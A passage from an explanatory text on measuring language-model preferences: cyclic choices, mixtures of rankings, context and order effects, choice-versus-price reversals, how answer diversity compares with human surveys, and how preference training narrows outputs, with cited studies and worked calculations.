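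The circle also creates an order effect in a model that has no bias towards either position. Suppose a user compares A with B and then compares the winner with C. C meets A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time, so its chance of winning overall is

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 ≈ 56%

A and B each win 22% of the time. Whichever joke enters last has the advantage.

A mixture of rankings can't explain every result either. In any one ranking, at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can be true, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%, however a model mixes its rankings. In the example, they add up to exactly 200%. The table shows what different results would rule out.

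| A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | One scale with equal noise | One ranking with uneven noise | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 10% | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

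In the second row, A beats C 70% of the time. If the jokes sat on a single scale with equal noise, the gap between A and C would be the largest of the three, so A should beat C at least 80% of the time. But a model could still rank the jokes ABC and choose less consistently between some pairs, such as a pun and a long story.

### Fifty jokes and seven models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such patterns in seven downloadable models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. In two factual tasks, they judged which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and under four prompts. In the joke task, two of these prompts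 cast the model as a professional comedian. The researchers labelled the options with random letters and repeated each question.

They first tested whether one scale with equal noise could explain the answers. For each set of three items, they measured how far the strongest item's win rate against the weakest fell short of what such a scale requires. In the table's second row, the shortfall is 10 percentage points. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the best-fitting single scale, without assuming the exact shape of the noise. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. This was also true within each combination of prompt and order, so switching between the comedian prompt and the plain one can't fully explain the shortfalls.

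This test rules out only the simplest version of a single ranking. To argue for several rankings, Chawla and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the choices. A Bradley–Terry ranking gives each joke a score and uses the logit rule from the hotel studies to turn the gap between two scores into a win rate. A joke that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of the time.

The alternative allows up to five such rankings, each with its own weight, and also lets the model toss a coin on some comparisons. Leaving out the coin tosses, suppose A beats B 90% of the time under a ranking with a weight of 0.6, and 20% of the time under another with a weight of 0.4. Overall, A wins

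0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%

A single ranking could produce 62% as well, so the evidence for a mixture has to come from how all the pairs fit together.

The next table gives the joke results. The excess shortfall is the real shortfall minus the simulated one, given as the median across the eight combinations of prompt and order. The effective number of rankings accounts for their weights, so two rankings count as 2 if they are weighted equally but as 1.4 if they are split 90–10.

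| Model | Excess shortfall, percentage points | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.12 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 | 2.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 | 1.64 (unreliable fit) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 1.88 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 3.49 (unreliable fit) |

Five of the seven models seem to need more than one ranking of the jokes, although two of those fits failed the researchers' reliability checks. The number of rankings corresponds poorly to the inconsistency it is meant to explain. Gemma 3 was more than twice as inconsistent as Gemma 4 by this measure, but the procedure found one ranking for Gemma 3 and about three for Gemma 4. Something other than a mixture of rankings must be responsible for Gemma 3's inconsistency.

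The evidence from the prediction test is also weakest for jokes. Chawla and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains for half-lives and the runaway car. They describe the gain for jokes as small or absent and attribute this to most models having close to one ranking. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their own count of five models out of seven.

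Even a good fit wouldn't show that a model has several senses of humour. On the city task, DeepSeek-R1's main ranking put Denver, the 19th largest city, 41st, while two others with a combined weight of 41% put it third. City size is a matter of fact, so these rankings don't reflect different tastes, and the researchers describe the pattern as structured confusion. A model could be confused about a joke in the same way, for example by catching a pun on some runs and missing it on others. The researchers also fitted the mixtures to answers pooled across all four prompts, so one "ranking" might partly reflect the comedian role.

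### When averaging creates a ranking

Pooling answers can make a model's choices look more orderly than they are. Suppose that when the options are listed in one order, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and that reversing the order lowers all three figures to 10%. Neither set of answers could come from a single ranking or a mixture of rankings, but their average, 50% on every pair, is consistent with either.

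Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found something similar for moral choices in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act that physically hurts someone. Each model compared seven kinds of wrong at six levels of severity, with each pair shown in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly, so sampling noise did not affect the results. One ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, and a mixture of rankings fitted only 13. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity.

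Averaging each model's 12 sets gave four of the five models what looked like a sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. The same problem could affect any win rate that averages over prompts and orders, including those for everyday choices such as jokes and baby names.

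### Rules that never form a ranking

Some intransitive choices come from a single rule applied without any randomness. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky gave people gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps while the prize fell. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, the next an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and the last an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. A person who ignores small differences in probability will choose the bigger prize from any two neighbouring gambles, and so prefer each gamble to the one after it. But the difference in probability between the first and last gambles is too large to ignore, so the same person chooses the last over the first, which makes the preferences circular.

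In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 20 open models gambles of this kind. The choices formed a circle in 330 of 6,000 sets of three gambles, and 222 of the circles ran in the direction Tversky's rule predicts. A quarter of those came from one model, Qwen 3 30B. Song and colleagues say people violate transitivity far less often on the same gambles. More generally, *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations as relatively scarce in both humans and animals.

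A mixture of rankings fitted most of these models' choices, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that a model has several rankings. A model that picks at random from every pair also fits a mixture perfectly, and the fit improved at higher temperatures, which push choices towards 50–50.

A better test is whether a model keeps to one ranking within a conversation. A person's choices can vary between occasions and still follow an order on each one. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports this pattern in patients with brain damage. If a model picked one of several rankings at the start of a conversation, seeing its earlier choices should help it keep to that ranking. Song and colleagues showed 12 models their last ten choices before each new one. On average, the number of conditions that one ranking fitted fell from 22.7 to 11.1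 out of 30, and the number that a mixture of rankings fitted fell from 26.4 to 16.7. This counts against several stable rankings, at least for these small and mostly older models choosing between gambles.

Circles may also be weak evidence about preferences when the options are nearly tied. Earlier work cited by *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found that they are more common among items of similar quality. The rate also varies between models. When models judged long answers to questions in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), it was 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Two decent jokes or two pleasant names are probably close to tied for many models, so a circle among them matters little to the user.

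### The same choice in a news article or a Reddit post

A model could also have a steady ranking within each situation that changes from one situation to another. If it ranked three jokes ABC for a Reddit post, BCA for a news article and CAB for a school essay, it would be consistent within each task, but pooling the three rankings would produce the voting cycle.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task in this way, calling the task the "deployment context". Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, made choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, "neutral" condition, the models received only the question. They could reason briefly before choosing.

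One experiment compared 15 countries on four matters of taste, such as which has better "vibes", and two matters of fact, such as life expectancy. Each model answered every question 20 times in each order. The researchers compared the contexts two at a time and found a significant difference in 37% of cases (40% for taste and 31% for fact).

To see how much of this was ordinary instability, they also tested the effects of paraphrasing and temperature on Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of this model's cases too, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the significance threshold they used, so temperature had no detectable effect.

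Every model favoured richer countries of the "Global North" more in the neutral condition, and less in the video script, than it did on average across contexts. Most of the experiments on names, shopping and waiting used a bare question or a short scenario, so their results might shift if the same choice came up while the model was writing something.

A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, ranging from gaining a dollar to nuclear war. The overall order hardly changed between contexts. The average rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order, and an outcome typically moved by two or three places. But 61% of outcomes moved significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and the rates at which models traded one outcome for another were less stable than the order. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. That ratio exaggerates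 the effect, because comparing the extremes of five estimates also picks up chance errors. The average difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55, which still makes the rates a poor basis for spending someone's money.

A model's choices can reasonably change with the context. Newspaper readers and video blog viewers may want different things, and a writer would take that into account. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences change or only their predictions of what the user expects.

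### Steady answers from a mixed model

Older evidence makes models look more consistent. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) gave models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared the answers across paraphrases, across four languages, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and between related questions on the same topic. The large models were fairly consistent on all four measures.

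The models were also at least as consistent as people across paraphrases and across related questions, the two measures on which people were tested. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, Llama 3's average inconsistency across related questions was 0.19, compared with 0.29 for people. Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia.

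These results don't conflict with the evidence for several rankings, because Moore and colleagues measured whether the distribution of answers stayed the same. A model that used the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, however the question was worded, would give the same distribution every time and so get a perfect consistency score. Yet it would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

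Their results also fit the later findings on context. Translating or paraphrasing a question changes its form, and paraphrasing had a fairly small effect on Llama 3.3 as well. Asking for a Reddit post changes the purpose of the answer.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A model can also reverse its ranking when asked for a price instead of a choice. Suppose one gamble offers an 80% chance of $10 and another a 20% chance of $40, so both pay $8 on average. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the safer gamble in such a pair but ask for more money to sell the riskier one.

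A preregistered experiment in 2026 found the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles and asked each model, in separate conversations, to choose between the two gambles and to set a selling price for each. If c is the share of runs that choose the safer gamble and v is the chance that it gets the higher price, then

choose the safer, price the riskier higher = c × (1 − v)

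choose the riskier, price the safer higher = (1 − c) × v

With c = 0.8 and v = 0.35, the first is 52% and the second is 7%, so choice and price disagree 59% of the time. This total is hard to interpret by itself, since it would be 50% for a model that answered at random. The first rate minus the second is more useful, because it equals c − v and should be close to zero if the disagreement is only noise.

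| Reasoning setting | Choose safer, price riskier higher | Choose riskier, price safer higher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 38.9% | 9.5% | 29.4 points |
| Highest | 25.4% | 5.3% | 20.1 points |

More reasoning reduced the reversal in all four models, but most of it remained. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so they could compare gambles. The experiment is self-published and the paper is unfinished, but the difference is too large and one-sided to be random error.

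Drawing rankings at random wouldn't explain the reversal either, because a model that used each ranking as often when pricing as when choosing would price the safer gamble higher about as often as it chose it. The question must therefore affect which gamble the model favors. One explanation of the human reversal is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while setting a price draws attention to the prize, because both are sums of money. This could apply to models too, or they may have learned the pattern from text about the human experiments.

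The human and model results are slightly different kinds of evidence. Lichtenstein and Slovic found contradictions within individual people, while each of the models' answers came from a separate conversation. A model might contradict itself less if it chose and set prices in the same conversation. But the test conditions match those of an assistant that recommends one option today and prices both tomorrow, with no memory of its first answer.

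### What a reported preference can claim

When GPT-5 Mini chose between two common American names and answered with only the name, it picked the one that starts with a vowel in 74% of comparisons, averaged over 50 wordings and both orders of the names. A report that includes these conditions is accurate whether the model has one ranking, several or none.

The claim that GPT-5 Mini prefers names that start with a vowel is stronger if it also covers how the model scores names out of ten, or which names it suggests in a letter to expectant parents. Each of those uses needs its own test, because even the direction of a preference can change with the question, as the reversal between choosing and pricing shows.

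Saying that the model *ranks* the names would be an even stronger claim. Blumer and colleagues arranged the names in a circle and compared only neighbours, so they never compared all three pairs within any group of three names. They therefore can't detect a cycle like the one with jokes A, B and C. Comparing each name with the one two places along would complete 200 such groups, but it would take another 20,000 comparisons per model.

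## How varied model answers are beside those of 15,000 people in five countries

Testing whether models offer as wide a range of answers as people want requires many models and a large sample of people. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and gave the same requests to 21 models. The team, mostly at Meta, first released the study in July 2025. The survey company YouGov matched each national sample to the population by age, gender, education and region, so the survey is much stronger evidence of people's preferences than the answers from the 100 online participants who did the thirty everyday tasks.

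### Two dimensions in one request for a gift

The 60 requests covered ordinary uses of a chatbot, such as asking what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece or how to talk to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose a favourite from four short answers to each. Three answers differed in their values; two took opposite sides and one fell in between. The fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's own models.

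About 70% of the requests used one of two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. One dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, individual choice, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (personal autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions).

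The gift for the niece shows how both could affect ordinary advice without making it bad. A traditional answer might suggest something the whole family can use and tell the buyer to ask the niece's parents first, while a secular-rational one might cite research on how children learn. A survival answer might recommend a cheap, sturdy tablet with parental controls. A self-expression answer might recommend a drawing tablet, so she can make whatever she likes.

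The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression answer as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0. A person's score on each dimension is the average of these values, so someone who picked two secular-rational answers and one balanced answer would score (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.83.

### Differences within and between countries

In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced answer and spread widely around it. In each country, a substantial number of people held each combination of values, including traditional with self-expression and secular-rational with survival.

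Results looked similar across the five countries, which is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are known for showing differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the requests were not political enough to reveal national differences. The World Values Survey asks about the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, and someone can hold firm views on both without wanting them to affect an everyday request, such as one for a packing list. For requests like these, an assistant would learn little from knowing a user's country, though several models do use it when they put a price on an hour of the user's time.

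Countries differ more in other respects, such as how people ask questions. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that models wrote when told to imagine they came from those countries. On measures of style, such as how ambiguous or open-ended a question was, the standard deviation was 0.0785 for people and 0.029 for models. Machine translation may have added some of the variation in the human questions.

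The spread within countries in the survey by Zhang and colleagues is probably smaller than it looks, because each score rests on very few choices. A participant saw about 14 requests on the two dimensions. The researchers left out every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time. If the dimensions had equal numbers of requests, an average American's score on each therefore came from

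20 × 0.70 × 0.39 ÷ 2 ≈ 2.7 choices

Someone who picked at random from the other three answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.41 on a single choice and 0.41 ÷ √2.7 ≈ 0.25 on the average. A country of such people would also have many people in every corner of the chart, so some of the real spread must be due to this kind of chance. Comparing each person's score on half of their requests with their score on the other half would show how much of the spread is stable.

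### Where the models cluster

The models answered each request 20 times in their own words, at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer the participants had seen. On the labelled answers from the survey, GPT-4o was right 80–84% of the time on the traditional versus secular-rational dimension and 88–91% of the time on the survival versus self-expression dimension.

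In English, nearly all of the 21 models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Scores in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values. Llama 3.1 8B was asked to introduce an essay on the importance of Wikipedia, and its English introduction mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi one emphasised free access, accuracy and saving time.

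Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. They took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the lowest scores were 0.5 and 0.6, someone with scores of 0.7 and 0.9 would count as covered, but someone with 0.7 and 0.4 would not. Since people's scores centre on the balanced answer, models clustered in any other corner would probably also have covered a minority. So the 41% reflects how tightly the models cluster more than whether they cluster in an unpopular place.

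The scoring makes that cluster look more extreme than it may be. An answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one scores 1, the same as choosing the firmly secular answer in the survey, so a model that always leaned slightly that way would get the highest possible score. Each model's score is also an average over all the requests on a dimension, while a person's is based on two or three choices, so the models' scores would vary less even if the underlying answers were equally varied. Neither problem explains why all 21 models lean in the same direction.

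Leaving out the default answer matters most when comparing models with people. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, against 25% expected by chance. The researchers had a good reason to exclude it, since it usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive and so gave that side two of the four options. People may also have liked it because it simply answered the request, while the others were generated to display a value. With the default included, people's scores shift towards self-expression but stay balanced between traditional and secular-rational. The evidence for a gap between models and people is therefore stronger on the traditional versus secular-rational dimension.

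### Asking one model for four different answers

Preference training can only teach differences that appear among the answers raters see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, a religious rater has to pick one of them, and the data record a secular reply as that person's preference.

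Developers usually produce the candidates by running a model several times. When the researchers drew four answers this way, the set included a traditional answer for only 15% of requests and a survival answer for 30%, averaged across models. If each answer has a 4% chance of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one in four is

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%

At that rate, it would take 23 answers to raise the chance to 60%, and nobody wants to rate 23 answers to one request.

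As a remedy, the researchers propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. They prompted one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither. In one example, a user says they are procrastinating and want to chat. When GPT-4o wrote four replies separately, all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four together, one suggested spending just five minutes on the task and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

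To test whether this helps training, the researchers took requests from PRISM, an existing dataset of conversations about values, and gathered candidate answers in three ways. GPT-4o played a rater who always favoured one value. The researchers then trained Llama models on its choices and had GPT-4o compare each trained model with the original. The table gives win rates against the original for Llama 3.3 70B trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method. A rate of 50% means training made no difference.

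| Value the rater favoured | Separate answers from one model | Separate answers from 21 models | Deliberately different answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Answers from one model told to vary them were far more useful for training than answers from 21 models that weren't. The varied answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases, across four training methods, two sizes of Llama and the four values. Each trained model learned to favour a single value, so the experiment shows that developers can steer a model towards neglected values, but not that its default answers become more varied.

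The raters in that experiment were simulated. Zhang and colleagues then used the same method to collect 233,319 choices from 3,603 real people in the five countries, and published them as the Community Alignment dataset. The median participant had 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which gives researchers more data for learning one person's preferences. The participants had to know some English and were more educated than intended.

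### Repetition within and between models

Drawing answers from 21 models helped so little because the models write similar things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity on 100 requests from real chatbot users, none of which had a single right answer. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models at temperature 1. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings. Identical answers have a similarity of 1, and answers to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

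When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The 25 models' 1,250 metaphors about time formed two main groups, a larger one calling time a river and a smaller one calling it a weaver. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

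More randomness did little to make the models' answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p, which keeps high-temperature text readable by dropping the least likely tokens. Even then, 61% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret because the study has no human answers to the same requests. Two answers to one request share a topic, and often a format, whoever writes them. If fifty people were asked for a metaphor about time, many of them would also compare it to a river. The comparison with unrelated requests gives a sense of the scale but can't show how much less varied the models are than people.

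Another of the researchers' measures suggests that the models still have distinct habits. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if each model had its own style, with no overlap, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable, because 50 answers drawn at random from 25 models would come from about that many.

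### When the raters themselves disagree

Developers use reward models, which score answers in place of human raters, and larger models that act as judges. Both need to recognise when two different answers are equally good. To test this, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human choices for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from six reward models, four judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score for an answer was the probability it gave to that answer.

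The automatic scores tracked average human ratings noticeably less well when people disagreed, and when the answers were of similar quality. Part of that drop is a matter of arithmetic. If one group of answers has human averages that vary only half as much as usual, a correlation of 0.5 will fall to

0.5 × 0.5 ÷ √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.28

even if the scoring is as accurate as before. Where 25 people split evenly between two answers, there is hardly any average preference left to track. The practical worry remains, because a reward model has to give each answer some score. If it scores one of two equally popular answers higher, training will favour that answer for no good reason.

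### The right overall shape on the wrong items

A model's answers can vary as much as people's, but on different questions. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 software engineers to compare 2,944 pairs of short programs. Both programs in a pair solved the same problem, but one might have more comments or be split into more parts. Three engineers and five models rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer program A) to 5 (strongly prefer program B).

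In the table, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much a model's overall mix of ratings differs from the engineers', and is 0 when the two are identical. The last column is the average distance between the model's rating of a pair and the engineers' mean rating of that pair.

| Model | Divergence from the overall human mix | Average distance on each pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.12 | 1.85 |
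| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.39 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.57 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 16B | 0.72 | 1.89 |

GPT-5 Mini came closest to the overall mix of human ratings but was second worst on individual pairs. A model could match that mix without reading any code, by drawing its ratings at random from the human ones.

In one pair, both programs solved the problem of packing the most valuable items into a limited space. The engineers were divided, and their ratings of 3, 2 and 1 showed mild preferences on both sides. GPT-5 Mini gave a 0, strongly preferring the slower program because it also listed which items to pack. The published distances don't show how often a model had a strong preference where the engineers were divided, since a model can also be far from the mean on a pair that everyone agrees about.

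The distances also cannot show whether a model is further from the engineers than they are from each other. Mokhova and colleagues report a human figure of 1.74, but this is the average gap between two engineers, while the models are measured by their distance from the engineers' mean. The engineers would look closer together if they were measured the same way. For example, if three engineers give 0, 2 and 4, the average gap between them is 2.67, but their average distance from the mean is 1.33.

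### How preference training can narrow answers

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model trained on their choices usually assumes the logit rule from the hotel studies. The gap between the two scores that fits a 70–30 split is

ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Training then adjusts the language model to earn a high reward without changing too much. In a standard version, it maximises

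average reward − β × departure from the starting model

The departure is the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the answers the new model gives, and β is the weight of the penalty. For two answers, the best solution is

new odds of A = old odds of A × exp(reward gap ÷ β)

If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the results are as follows.

| Penalty weight β | Odds of A to B | Share of answers that are A |
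|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | About 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

With a weight of 1, the model reproduces the split among raters. With a weight of 0.1, it almost never gives B, the answer that three in ten raters preferred. Even a starting model that gave B nine times as often as A would end up giving A about 530 times as often as B.

Lowering β has the same effect here as lowering the temperature, since both divide a score before the exponential. Undoing a β of 0.1 would take a temperature of 10, at which a model writing whole sentences would produce nonsense. This may be one reason higher temperatures added so little variety in both studies.

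A small error by the reward model can have a similar effect. If raters split evenly but the reward model scores A higher by 0.5, a weight of 0.1 gives odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1, in favor of A. So the poor tracking of evenly matched answers is more serious than a modest drop in correlation would suggest.

The calculation assumes that one reward represents all the raters, that the reward model learns the 70–30 gap exactly, and that training continues until it reaches the best solution. Real training usually stops earlier, and real requests have far more than two possible answers. β also means little unless the scale of the rewards is known, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

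When Zhang and colleagues gave the penalty a low weight of 0.05, one of their models began counting or repeating itself, and they had to raise the weight to 0.2. Under another training method, models trained on the PRISM answers with a low penalty replied "no" to almost everything. These failures support the general idea that the penalty preserves variety, but they don't confirm the formula, because the models had broken down rather than developed a narrow preference.

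Preference training is only one possible cause of the repetition. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether it comes from pretraining data, alignment, memorisation or text written by other models. Borah and colleagues suspect that heavier preference training is the cause, because Llama 3 8B was closest to people in their study and GPT-5 was furthest, but those models also differ in size, data and developer. In the study that followed Olmo through its training, most of the favourites that persisted after rewording were already present after pretraining.

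The formula could explain why separate companies end up with similar models without copying one another. If each company's raters favour A 70–30, every company's model will give A nearly every time. The formula doesn't explain why models lean secular-rational, since the people surveyed were balanced on that dimension, though the raters may have been less balanced. Zhang and colleagues note that just 28 people made most of the choices in one widely used dataset from Anthropic.

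### A dependable default or a shared nudge

There is a reasonable case for uniform answers. Someone who asks which gadget to buy for a niece gets similar advice on any day and from any company. As with the travellers' flights, varying the answers at random would suit fewer people than a popular default. People chose Llama's default answer more than half the time in three countries, so it was the most popular single choice in at least those three. A user who wants something else can ask for it, since the same models readily write traditional answers when told to vary their values.

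The first objection is that someone who would have found comfort in a religious reply may not ask for one, and may never learn that the assistant could have written it. Another company's assistant would probably give the same secular reply. A tendency too slight for any one user to notice could still matter when millions of people encounter it every day. Jiang and colleagues worry that repeated exposure to similar answers will make people's own thinking more alike. They didn't measure this effect, but 15% of the open-ended requests in their collection asked for ideas or brainstorming, where the user presumably wants something they wouldn't get elsewhere.

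How much harm uniform answers do depends on the request. A consistent default does little harm when someone is choosing a flight or a pack of batteries, as long as they can override it. When offering condolences, a model would help more by asking one question about the user's beliefs than by varying its answers at random. Variety is useful even to a single user who wants a wedding toast or a metaphor about time, and asking for four different versions in one message is likely to produce more variety than making the same request four times.

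## Asking a model to predict what people would choose

The models that leaned secular by default could still write traditional answers when told to vary their values, so a model's default answers can leave out much of what it has learned about people. Suppose an assistant by default pays $100 for an extra hotel star when it books for a user, but predicts $10 when asked what most guests would pay. Even if the prediction is exactly right, a typical guest who lets the assistant book will overpay.

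Training can also stop a model from giving an answer that many people give. In *Large Language Models for Market Research*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) had models answer a July 2020 survey that asked American adults to choose one of two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines or neither. The researchers had to leave out people who chose neither because the safety rules of many public models don't permit that answer, even though the models had presumably read plenty of text by people who refused vaccines.

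### Choosing between two completed lives

Some of the best evidence on how well a model predicts people's trade-offs comes from choices much more important than which hotel room to book. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed people and GPT-5.4 pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. A sample story in the paper, which wasn't used in the study, follows Mia, a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, spends heavily on cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

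The researchers used 28 such stories and varied some details at random. The age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and household income was within a third of a typical figure for the person's occupation. Some versions included a sentence about hardship at work or good health. The rest of each story stayed much the same, so the researchers could estimate how much each detail mattered, as in the hotel studies.

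The human answers came from 2,907 Americans, who made 29,748 choices in spring 2025. The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, gender, race, education and income. GPT-5.4 then chose between the same pairs of stories. The task was the same, except that people saw six pairs in a row and the model received each pair in a separate request.

The model also couldn't have copied the human results, because the researchers tested it before releasing those results. Chandra et al. (*Living Large or Long*, 2025) had publicly registered the survey's design in March 2025, but the registration contains no results.

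The model's instructions began "You are an adult American, over 18 years old" and asked which of two options it preferred. To get a direct answer, the researchers also wrote the start of its reply, "I prefer the life of the person in Option", so the model only had to add a letter. In a second version, the model reasoned before choosing.

This is a persona prompt, which differs from asking what most Americans would choose or asking the model to choose for a user. The study therefore shows how well GPT-5.4 answers as an American, but not whether it would apply the same trade-offs when helping a user decide between a safe job and a dangerous one that pays more. Running the same pairs under all three instructions would separate the model's predictions from its default preferences.

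### A better guide than another person

GPT-5.4's answers predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same life 61% of the time, while GPT-5.4's answers matched a randomly chosen person's choice about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first.

This is partly because people's answers are noisy. When the same person saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they repeated their choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that people answer at random some of the time and otherwise follow a fixed preference. If the random share is ν, the correlation between a person's two answers should be

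(1 − ν)² = 0.489, so ν ≈ 0.30

After removing this noise, they estimate that in an average pair 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% prefer the other. The noise makes the split look more even, with the majority's share falling to

0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 50% = 71%

Someone who always knew which life the majority preferred would therefore match a random person's answer 71% of the time. GPT-5.4's 66% to 68% covers most of the gap between 61% and 71%. The model has the same advantage as the assistant that always books the most popular flight.

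Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning. Their formula assumes that the model guesses in the remaining pairs and is right half the time. On that assumption, the model's preferred life matches the majority's in about 93% of pairs when answering directly and 96% when reasoning. The 86% and 92% estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so all four figures are uncertain.

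### Extra years against extra income

Predicting which life people would choose is easier than matching the trade-offs they make, because one life is often better in several ways at once. The researchers measured the trade-off between income and longevity as the ratio of their weights, so the greater noise in people's answers doesn't distort it.

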